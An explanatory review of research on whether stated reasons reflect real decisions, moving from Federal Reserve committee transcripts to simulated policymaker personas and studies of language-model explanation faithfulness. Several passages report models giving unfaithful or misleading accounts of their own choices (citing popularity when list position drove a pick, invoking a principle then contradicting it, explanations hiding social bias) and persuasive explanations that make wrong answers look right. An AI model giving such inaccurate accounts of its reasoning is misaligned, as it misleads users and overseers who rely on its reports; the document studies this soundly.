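*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) hand-codes the FOMC transcripts from 1966 to 1990, recording what each participant wanted and why. Their 2025 essay on the same work, *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, reports that in many meetings members proposed two, three or more different policies. *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (Ellen Meade, 2005) compares what members said with how they voted from 1989 to 1997. Members voiced disagreement about the interest rate roughly 30 per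 cent of the time but formally dissented only about 7.5 per cent of the time.

The chair's influence helps explain the difference. Howes and colleagues found that the chair's preferred change in rates passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had a weak effect. Members also had less influence on later decisions after they dissented.

A member of a rate-setting committee can have one set of reasons for preferring a rate and another for voting with the majority. For example, a regional bank president who wanted to hold rates might vote for a cut to keep some influence with the chair, then defend the cut in a speech the following week by pointing to a weak labour market. That argument could be sincere and still omit the reason that settled the vote, and a model that simulated the president and reproduced the speech perfectly would omit it too.

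### How publication changed what members said

The transcripts reveal much more than the votes do, but the prospect of publication may have changed what members said. Until autumn 1993, most FOMC members did not know that the Fed kept verbatim transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish them after a delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used this change as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They expected publication to matter more to newer members, who had reputations to build, so they compared how newer and more experienced members changed afterwards.

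Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured the change with a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. Newer members came to the discussion of the economy better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures, but they engaged less with their colleagues in the policy debate. The researchers interpret the first change as discipline and the second as conformity. Using a further measure of how much members influenced one another's topics, they concluded that the benefit from discipline was probably larger than the harm from conformity.

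Their evidence consists entirely of members' words, so it shows that speech changed, but not whether the reasons behind the votes did. A newer member who stopped challenging the chair may have held the same objections as before. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated meetings from 2000 onward, and all the transcripts available for those meetings come from after this change. The older transcripts are probably more candid, because for most of the period that Howes and colleagues coded, members did not expect outsiders ever to read their words.

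### Influences that seldom appear in members' reasons

Economists have also looked for influences on votes without relying on members to name them. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) estimated what inflation each FOMC member since 1951 would expect, based on the inflation they had lived through. These estimates helped predict members' votes, their inflation forecasts and the tone of their speeches. Members with more experience of high inflation leaned towards higher rates. Henry Wallich, a Fed governor who had lived through Germany's hyperinflation as a child, dissented 27 times.

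The researchers did use members' own words here, scoring speeches for how hawkish they sounded, but the score does not record whether speakers attributed their views to personal experience. The result also does not make members' stated reasons false. If living through high inflation leads a member to forecast more of it, "inflation will stay too high" may accurately explain why that member voted to raise rates. It leaves out only why the member expected high inflation.

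Local conditions may work in a similar way. In *Regional Dissent*, Bobrov, Kamdar and Ulate (2025) found that regional presidents were about nine percentage points more likely to dissent in favour of looser policy when their district's unemployment rate was one percentage point above the national rate. This estimate is based on votes and unemployment figures, not the reasons presidents gave. The influence isn't necessarily hidden, since presidents routinely describe their districts at meetings, but a president might be reluctant to say that local unemployment had decided a vote on national policy.

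Political pressure is harder to reconcile with the official reasons. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) draws on White House recordings in which President Nixon presses Burns, the chair of the Fed, for expansionary policy ahead of the 1972 election. This evidence is unusually direct because it includes what Burns said in private as well as in public. But the recordings cannot show that Burns would have set tighter policy without this pressure, since he may also have thought the economy needed support.

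Unlike inflation experienced in childhood, pressure from the President can change a member's vote without changing the member's view of the economy. The member then has to find an economic argument for the vote. Howes and colleagues attribute considerable influence to the chair, and their sample covers Burns's whole term, so pressure on him alone could have moved the entire committee. The other members could then have voted for easier policy without hearing from the President.

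### Evidence that members mean what they say

Several studies have found connections between members' stated reasons and other things they did. Without such connections, stated reasons would be useless as evidence. Laarits and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They used what members said in meetings to estimate how strongly each one believed that a tight labour market, with few people out of work, pushes up inflation, and then compared these estimates with the forecasts that members had submitted separately.

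A member who believes in a strong link between unemployment and inflation should forecast higher inflation than colleagues do when unemployment is low and lower inflation when it is high, and the forecasts showed this pattern. A member who was only trying to look tough on inflation would have no obvious reason to forecast less of it than colleagues in a slump. The pattern suggests that members' arguments in meetings reflect beliefs they really use, at least when they make forecasts.

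Howes and colleagues found a similar connection between beliefs and reasons. Participants who thought that interest rates mainly affect output and jobs were more likely to cite output when arguing for lower rates. Those who saw a stronger effect on prices stressed inflation when arguing for higher rates. This is weaker evidence than the forecasts provide. The beliefs and the reasons come from the same transcripts, so speakers could produce the pattern by being consistent, even if they weren't candid.

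Shapiro and Wilson (2022), in *Taking the Fed at Its Word*, used the tone of internal meetings to estimate the goals of the Federal Reserve's policy committee. They assumed that members sound more negative when the economy is further from where they want it, and looked for the inflation rate at which members sounded least negative. For 2000 to 2013, this gave an implicit target of about 1.5 per cent, below the 2 per cent that economists usually assumed. Tone also depended strongly on output growth and the stock market, and less on how much slack members saw in the economy.

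These results support the view that the transcripts contain information about members' aims. But Shapiro and Wilson inferred the 1.5 per cent target from patterns across many meetings, without needing any member to state it. Their estimate also describes the committee as a whole, so it does not show whether the reason a member gave for a particular vote was the real one.

Researchers can also check a transcript by interviewing the people in it. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2014), Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey interviewed key participants for *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* about how they had reached decisions. Interviews can reveal that a researcher has misread a discussion, but they are less useful for finding influences that members never noticed or would prefer not to mention. They also take place long after the event, when Ericsson and Simon would expect people to rely more on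 inference.

### What a match with the record is worth

Much like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a language model trained on decades of central bank writing can produce the reasons a rate-setter would plausibly give without any information about what happened in that person's mind. Wang draws on the same psychology to warn that a model may attach convincing reasons to a choice without identifying what caused it. If the rate-setter and the model both rely on the profession's usual explanation for holding rates, their reasons will match even when that explanation is wrong for the vote in question.

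A match on an unusual reason is better evidence that the model has captured how a particular member argues. Many people could guess that Austan Goolsbee would mention inflation in December 2025, but fewer would guess his argument about missing data. Even a match on that argument would not show that it explains his vote, because that requires evidence the model cannot supply.

A decision maker's later behaviour can provide some evidence of whether a stated reason was the real one. In February 2026, Alan Taylor argued for a rate cut because forecasts kept moving towards lower inflation. He stopped voting for cuts after the Gulf conflict pushed up energy prices, as one would expect if this reason had guided his February vote. One change of vote proves little, but a stated reason deserves more trust if it keeps predicting a member's decisions as conditions change.

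A poor match is also hard to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the member or may have named a reason the member left out. A simulated Arthur Burns who attributed easy money in 1972 to the coming election would score badly against the reasons the committee published, even though the Nixon tapes show that Nixon did pressure Burns.

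## Plausibility: when a rationale convinces or sounds like the person

A rationale can seem plausible because the argument is convincing or because it sounds like the person who supposedly gave it. A careful case for holding rates until missing data arrives would convince many economists, but it wouldn't sound much like Jeffrey Schmid. A weak argument could still sound exactly like Kevin Warsh if it were a blunt one-liner about inflation. Researchers measure the two kinds of plausibility differently, and they can measure both without looking up why the member voted as they did.

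### How researchers measure plausibility

Researchers usually test whether an argument is convincing by asking people. They can ask readers to rate the argument itself, but they learn more by asking how likely a claim seems after reading the argument, or whether readers accept the answer it supports. Those questions show whether the argument changed what readers believe.

Plausibility ratings depend on who the raters are. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may make a medical explanation convincing to a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Similarly, crowdworkers could judge whether a simulated monetary policy dissent reads well, but few would notice that the argument attributed to Schmid is Austan Goolsbee's.

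Some researchers use a language model as the rater because it is cheaper. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several such systems, including MT-Bench, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores another model's answers from 1 to 10.

To test whether a text sounds like a particular person, researchers often train a program called a classifier to identify the speaker or to tell real text from generated text. They can also run a kind of Turing test, in which people see a real passage and a generated one and say which is real.

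### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several recent experiments as evidence that models' explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong. They borrow the term "adversarial helpfulness" from Ajwani and colleagues for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. The experiments support the general claim, though some of the effects are small.

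Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. People then rated how likely each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). An argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on another, but lowered the average rating of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that calling an obvious answer "plausible" understates how likely it is and makes readers doubt it.

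The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters may explain part of these changes. Comparing the two kinds of argument avoids that problem. Wrong answers scored 0.9 to 1.0 points higher when people read an argument for them than when they read one against them.

Palta and colleagues also had 17 language models rate the same answers. Arguments in favour raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. They also raised the models' ratings of right answers, although people's ratings of those answers had fallen. A researcher who used a model to estimate how convincing a rationale is to human readers could therefore get the size of the effect wrong, and sometimes its direction.

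In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants saw questions with an AI's answer and a deliberately persuasive explanation, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. When they said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. People presumably relied on their own knowledge mostly when they had some, so this doesn't show that trying harder would help anyone resist a persuasive explanation. The explanations were most persuasive when they resembled neutral expert writing, and central bankers tend to write that way too.

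Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, directly measured whether people accepted an AI's answers, which is not quite the same as whether they trusted them. The researchers gave secondary-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

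| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning before its answer | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People shown one-sided arguments accepted more answers, both right and wrong. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the rise in acceptance of those answers from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent amounts to about four judgments and could easily be chance. Even the lower figure for two-sided arguments needs confirming in a larger experiment.

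In the same experiment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments, but for only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning texts that the model had written before giving its answer. Yet a different model, which had played no part in producing the answers, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards.

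Explanations can also make people more accurate. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one party should trust another, and model-written explanations improved their accuracy by 29 per cent. This is compatible with the other experiments, because if a model is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to make them more accurate.

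None of these experiments tested whether a named person held a given reason. That is probably harder to judge from the text alone, because a sound argument may not be one that person holds. Wang notes that readers sometimes rate models' explanations as stronger than crowdworkers'. A simulated Goolsbee might therefore argue for waiting more convincingly than the real Goolsbee did in his short statement, and get higher ratings by adding arguments he never used.

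### Simulated local-government meetings

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, simulated an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They turned public Zoom recordings into 122 transcripts with named speakers, then fine-tuned (further trained) three language models on what each speaker had said. In some versions they also labelled each remark by its purpose, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification.

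They used three scores to measure how closely a simulated speaker resembled the real one:

- **Perplexity** measures how well the model predicts words that the real speaker said in passages kept out of its training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words or word pieces. Fine-tuning and labels together reduced it from 20.37 to 6.64.
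- **Classifier fool rate** is the share of generated remarks that a classifier accepts as the target speaker's. Without labels, fine-tuning raised it from between 0.26 and 0.38, depending on the model, to between 0.51 and 0.58.
- **Speaker attribution accuracy** is the share that a second classifier assigns to the right person when it has to choose between all the speakers. It rose from between 0.15 and 0.20 to between 0.23 and 0.31.

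The fool rate is easy to misread because its classifier was trained to tell speakers apart, not to tell real remarks from generated ones. A generated remark can pass because it is more like the target speaker than like any of the other speakers, even if the real person would never have made it.

People also struggled to recognise the real meetings. Crowdworkers saw two four-turn excerpts, one real and one simulated, and picked out the real one 45.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. With simulations based on Meta's LLaMA model, they picked the real one 36 per cent of the time, so they usually mistook the simulation for the real meeting. But they could hardly judge whether an excerpt sounded like a particular councillor, only whether it read like a meeting, because they had no particular knowledge of the speakers.

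Merrill and Srivastava also checked whether simulated speakers voted in line with their own comments. In the versions with labels, fine-tuning made all three models sound more like the speakers but lowered this consistency, for instance from 0.93 to 0.74 for LLaMA. The margins of error are wide, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign that models that imitated the speakers better also voted more consistently with their comments. Even perfect consistency would only show that a simulated member's vote followed from its own comments, and the real member might have voted the other way. The researchers leave "stronger decision-level validation" to future work.

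### Personas of 17 Fed policymakers

Helm and Dassori measured resemblance more strictly, using personas of 17 of the 19 voting and nonvoting participants on the Fed's committee. All the personas run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They divide resemblance into identifiability, which is how reliably a classifier can tell which persona wrote an answer, and detectability, which is how reliably it can tell a persona's text from the real member's.

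To measure identifiability, they asked every persona the same 30 questions about monetary policy. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a classifier to match answers to personas. With three retrieved statements, the classifier's success rate averaged 48 per cent and ranged from 30 to 93 per cent across personas. Schmid's rate was the highest, although his collection was the smallest, with 83 statements.

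This test compares the personas only with one another. If Helm and Dassori had swapped Schmid's and Goolsbee's documents, the classifier could have told the two personas apart just as easily, even though each would have argued like the wrong person.

Detectability does involve the real member. The researchers set aside 40 statements by each member, showed the persona the first half of each one, and had it write the rest. A classifier then tried to separate the generated endings from the real ones. Write R for the classifier's error rate and R₀ for the error rate from guessing, which is one half when there are equal numbers of real and generated texts. Detectability is then

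D = 1 − R / R₀

If the classifier sorts a share A of the texts correctly, this becomes D = 2A − 1. A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. In practice, Helm and Dassori use 2 × max(A, 1 − A) − 1, because a classifier that is usually wrong has also found a difference, and reversing its answers would make it usually right.

With three retrieved statements, average detectability was 0.23, meaning the classifier was right about 61.5 per cent of the time. With only a biography, it was about 0.5, or 75 per cent. The researchers also ran the test on two sets of the same member's real statements, which gave a floor of 0.15, or 57.5 per cent. The floor is above zero at least partly because the formula counts chance departures from 50 per cent in either direction as detection. By this measure, the personas with retrieved statements came close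 to the members' own texts.

However, the test was fairly easy. One statement begins "We want to ensure that inflation remains near our symmetric", which almost any central banker would finish with the 2 per cent goal. When the persona saw only the first tenth of each statement, detectability rose to 0.55, meaning the classifier was right more than three-quarters of the time.

The "real" statements also appear to be sentences that GPT-4o mini wrote by summarizing the members' speeches and transcripts. If so, the classifier had to separate GPT-4o mini's imitation of a member from the same model's summary of that member, and their shared style would make this harder. Nobody who knows the members' speeches well tried to tell the two apart.

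Helm and Dassori then ranked the personas from most dovish (inclined to keep rates low) to most hawkish by comparing their answers with typical statements of each kind. They compared this ranking with the members' reputations in the press using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.63. A ranking based on the average of each member's collected statements, with no generated text, also scored 0.63, so the personas added little here.

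Single questions about a member's priorities reproduced the press ranking better (0.30 on average) than questions about timing and tactics (0.16). A vote at a particular meeting is often about timing, as Goolsbee's was in December 2025, so a persona that captured his general priorities perfectly might still miss his reason for that vote.

### The rate index

Helm and Dassori also used the personas to predict the committee's decisions. They added current inflation, unemployment and interest rates to each question, scored every answer from dovish to hawkish, and averaged the scores into one index. A simple classifier then used the index to predict whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates at each of the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

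| Method | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Repeat the committee's previous decision | 78% |
| Persona index | 69% |
| Ask each persona to vote | 53% |
| Use the economic figures without personas | 50% |
| Always predict a hold | 47% |

The index predicted decisions much better than the economic figures alone, so the members' past statements seem to contain useful information. But it did worse than assuming the committee would repeat its last decision, and it missed all six cuts. It did predict two of the seven decisions that differed from the previous one, all of which that assumption gets wrong.

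Part of the index's success may also come from leakage, meaning the model already had information about the outcomes. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in late 2023, and on later meetings the index was no more accurate than always predicting a hold.

The index was better at predicting the general direction of rates. Its level correlated most strongly with the level of rates eight meetings later, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84, compared with 0.42 at the same meeting. Helm and Dassori describe this as a lead of about three quarters, although eight scheduled meetings normally span a year.

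Even a much more accurate index would be little evidence of anyone's reasons, because it reduces 17 sets of answers to a single number. Swapping Schmid's reasons for Goolsbee's might not change that number. The personas' votes also predicted decisions much less well than the tone of their answers did, so a persona's rationale for its vote would explain the less predictive output.

To test whether a persona gives a member's reasons for a particular vote, a researcher would have to cut off the persona's information just before the meeting, ask it about that vote, and compare its reasons with those the member stated.

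### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) draws a similar distinction for the simulated customers that companies use to test sales chatbots. A simulated customer has communicative fidelity if it talks like a real one, and decision fidelity if its willingness to buy changes as a real customer's would.

Chen had 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of them. For the main test, Chen stopped 374 conversations at up to three points and had a language model write the customer's next message. Another model call rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Since both messages followed the same conversation, any difference should come from the simulator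 rather than from what the sales agent had said.

The simulated messages were too keen by 0.40 points for customers who didn't later pay, but by only 0.09 points for those who did. Among non-buyers, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. In one case, a real customer who was about to leave wrote "Busy" and the simulator wrote "How much?", though both are believable messages from a customer.

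Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This reduced the average error from +0.24 to −0.04. But checking only the average would miss that simulated buyers were now too reluctant (−0.19), non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10), and the gap between the two groups had barely changed.

Chen concludes that the simulator has all the information it needs and lacks only a realistic way of losing interest. That seems too strong, because the simulator sees only the conversation, while the customer also knows how much they want the service and what they can afford. Even a perfect forecaster who saw only the conversation would seem too keen when compared with people who later refused, and too reluctant when compared with people who later paid. The same pattern remained after the new instruction. The original simulator was clearly too cooperative overall, but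 some of the remaining gap may reflect facts that the conversation doesn't reveal.

The study also covers only one unusual market, and language models labelled all the messages. Chen repeated the labelling with another company's model and found a similar gap, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one labeller. Human labels would still be better.

Simulated committee members have the same limit. A persona built from public documents has no access to what a business contact told a regional bank president last week, or to a private conversation with the chair. Imitating the president's style better cannot supply that information, so if it decided the vote, the persona's rationale could include it only by guesswork.

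### What plausible rationales are good for

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that generated explanations can be useful even when it is doubtful that they describe the model's own process. A model can rephrase a technical explanation for non-experts. It can also give decision makers arguments to consider, for example by listing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaving the decision to the doctor. Several models can present different sides of a question to a deliberating group. Palta and colleagues likewise suggest using models to stress-test people's arguments and offer alternatives.

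For these purposes, the source of an argument matters little. If a simulated Catherine Mann produced a good objection to a rate cut, a real committee could discuss it on its merits, whether or not Mann had thought of it.

Plausible rationales can also suggest hypotheses. For example, a simulated member's rationale for voting for the December 2025 cut might include worry about a particular weakness in the labour market. A researcher could then look for that concern in the real member's speeches, and eventually in the transcript. Researchers can reasonably use plausibility to choose which ideas to check first, as long as they don't also count it as evidence that an idea is true.

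Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an explanation that is unfaithful to the model. This applies when someone uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the model's answer, as the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had to. It is too strict when readers can check the argument themselves. For example, an economist can look up the inflation figures that a simulated member cites and decide whether they support a hold.

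## Faithfulness to the model's own decision process

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the model's output. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from the rationale alone, because two models could write the same sentence about inflation when only one of them used the inflation figure.

A rationale that helps people decide isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting didn't reflect how the system reached its answers.

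Most tests therefore derive predictions about the model from its rationale. Researchers can check these predictions by running the model again, but they cannot rerun a decision made by a person such as Jeffrey Schmid.

### Changing the inputs a rationale cites

The most direct test changes something that the rationale presents as decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper about training models to be consistent with themselves, gives a formal version. Let p be the prompt and c the model's written reasoning. The researcher writes a new prompt, p′, that changes the factors c treats as decisive, and the model answers it from scratch. The reasoning is faithful if the answers to p and p′ are both what c implies.

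Suppose a simulated Schmid votes to hold rates, and the rationale cites inflation of 3 per cent. The new prompt might change only the inflation figure, to 2 per cent. If the vote then switched to a cut, that would support the rationale. But if the rationale had added that Schmid would hold even at 2 per cent, the same switch would count against it.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so running each prompt once is not enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this objection to existing tests, and also note that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. A researcher should therefore run each prompt many times, ask for a rationale every time, and compare how often the model votes to hold.

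The researcher also has to change things the rationale leaves out. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a test that inserts one word into a text a model has already classified. In one example, adding "exultantly" changed the model's answer, and its new explanation mentioned the word. In another, "grayish" had a large effect, but the explanation did not mention it. The test measures the effect as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after the change. With only two possible votes, the distance is the change in the probability of either one. If the probability of a hold falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the distance is 0.5. Explanations score well if they mention words with large effects more often than words with small ones.

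Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for hidden causes. An AI agent reads a model's responses to real users' prompts, finds something unexpected, and tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt to find what causes it. In one case, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked the cartoon Phineas and Ferb in all 30 runs, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made much the same mistake when they favoured the right-hand stockings and never mentioned position.

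A vote that doesn't change is harder to interpret. The real Schmid gave three reasons for his votes to hold, and a simulated Schmid might treat any one of them as sufficient. Lowering inflation in the briefing would then leave the vote unchanged even if the rationale was accurate. The researcher could change several factors at once, but the briefing might stop making sense. If it reports inflation of 2 per cent and still includes last week's speech about high inflation, the vote is poor evidence of how either affects the decision.

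In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used a second language model to change whole concepts in a question, not single words, while keeping the question realistic. A statistical model then estimated how much each concept had influenced the answer. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some explanations of medical answers were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

Researchers can also work out what drives a model from a large number of its decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. One set of problems concerned public policies, which the prompt rated low, medium or high on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. From the choices on 400 problems of each kind, they estimated a weight β for each attribute:

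log-odds of choosing option A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here each d is option A's advantage over option B on one attribute. The estimated driver is the attribute whose βd most supports the predicted choice.

On new problems, these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. For the policy problems, the figures were 83.2 and 69.7 per cent. The driver is estimated from weights that mispredict about a fifth of the choices, so some of the mismatches may reflect errors in the estimate rather than in the models' explanations. The models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they were clearly not naming attributes at random. The same method would suit a simulated committee member, because it can vote on hundreds of invented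 briefings in an afternoon.

### Predicting votes from a rationale

Another kind of test measures whether a rationale helps someone predict what the model will do, a property called counterfactual simulatability. The predictor is usually another language model. It sees the original prompt, the model's answer and an altered prompt, and predicts the answer to the altered prompt. It then predicts again with the rationale in view. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), slightly simplified, the two predictions are

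ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the predictor, x the original prompt, y the model's answer, e the explanation and x′ the altered prompt. The predictor has the same information both times except for e, so the difference in accuracy measures what the explanation adds.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this difference into a score, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG). If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

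NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. A score of 1 means the explanation makes the predictions perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it misleads.

For example, suppose a simulated Schmid votes to hold when inflation is 2.8 per cent and unemployment is 4.4 per cent. Its rationale is that inflation is too far above 2 per cent for a cut, and that only a large rise in unemployment would change this. The researcher tries five altered briefings, with these invented results:

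| Change to the briefing | Model's vote | Prediction without the rationale | Prediction with the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rises to 3.4 per cent | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Inflation falls to 2.1 per cent | Cut | Hold (wrong) | Cut |
| Unemployment rises to 4.9 per cent | Hold | Cut (wrong) | Hold |
| Unemployment rises to 6.5 per cent | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Share prices fall by 20 per cent | Cut | Hold (wrong) | Hold (wrong) |

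Accuracy rises from 2 out of 5 to 4 out of 5, so the NSG is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. In the remaining error, falling share prices changed the vote, and nothing in the rationale would have led a reader to expect that.

The NSG becomes unstable when the predictor already does well. If it got 19 of 20 votes right without the rationale, one more correct prediction with it would raise the NSG from 0 to 1. This is a problem for rate votes because a simulated member that nearly always votes to hold is easy to predict. The test therefore needs many briefings that change the vote.

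### The case for models' explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, on seven datasets. Each item describes a person or situation and includes a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For most of the datasets, the altered cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided medically impossible patients. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and averaged results over five predictor models.

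Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains are 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the largest possible improvement (NSG), and about a third for the best models.

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The gain rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Extra reasoning effort made little difference. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable.

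Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. Between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

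The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas like this one to 42.8 per cent for diagnosing diabetes. Interest-rate decisions involve trade-offs between inflation and jobs, so the lower figure may be the better guide to them, though this is a guess.

To test whether models have special knowledge of their own decisions, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain fell in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the substitute explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model would offer for the same answer.

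There are other reasons for caution about simulated committees. These tasks had short lists of features and two possible answers, while a simulated member reads a long briefing and may choose among several rates. The models also had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons.

### Evidence against them

Hong and Roth (2026) also obtained a positive result in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations helped both people and model judges predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, but the improvement depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the questions. On one set, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 per cent of the time before it saw an explanation. It did worse than guessing apparently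 because it could decline to answer, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to guess.

Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it, so putting the reasoning first does not guarantee a more informative rationale.

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations that Qwen3-8B and a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, gave for unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. Neither model's explanations improved the predictions of five other models, which ranged from a small open model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

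This is the strongest evidence against relying on models' rationales, but the choice of cases matters. The agent had selected behaviour because it was unexpected, and ordinary reasons would almost certainly explain such behaviour poorly. The two studies are compatible if models can identify what usually drives a decision but are poor at identifying what was peculiar about a particular one. That would be a serious weakness in a simulated committee, because surprising votes are the ones that most need explaining.

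Even after Karvonen and colleagues trained the models on tens of thousands of the agent's findings, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific and often wrong details. Training the models to answer a narrower question, whether a given edit would change their behaviour, worked much better. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so this experiment provided no evidence of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

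It is also uncertain how well any of these tests measure faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) checked how often various tests, including input changes and simulatability, score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. All of them often did no better than chance.

Different tests can also favour different explanations. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on one test and checked whether they improved on others. Four of the tests alter the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and measure how the model's answer changes. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons with science questions and 51 of 72 with logic questions. Improvement should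 have carried over far more reliably if the tests all measured the same thing.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used three methods to classify the same 10,276 responses to prompts with planted hints. The share classified as faithful ranged from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, depending on the method. One good score is therefore not enough to call a simulated committee's reasoning faithful.

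### From reasoning to conclusion to action

A rationale can fail because its stated conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning, or because the model doesn't act on that conclusion. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested for these failures separately by having language models play poker. Poker suits this purpose because simple arithmetic gives a reference action for each decision. The arithmetic compares the player's equity, roughly the chance of winning the pot, with the pot odds, the chance needed to justify paying to stay in.

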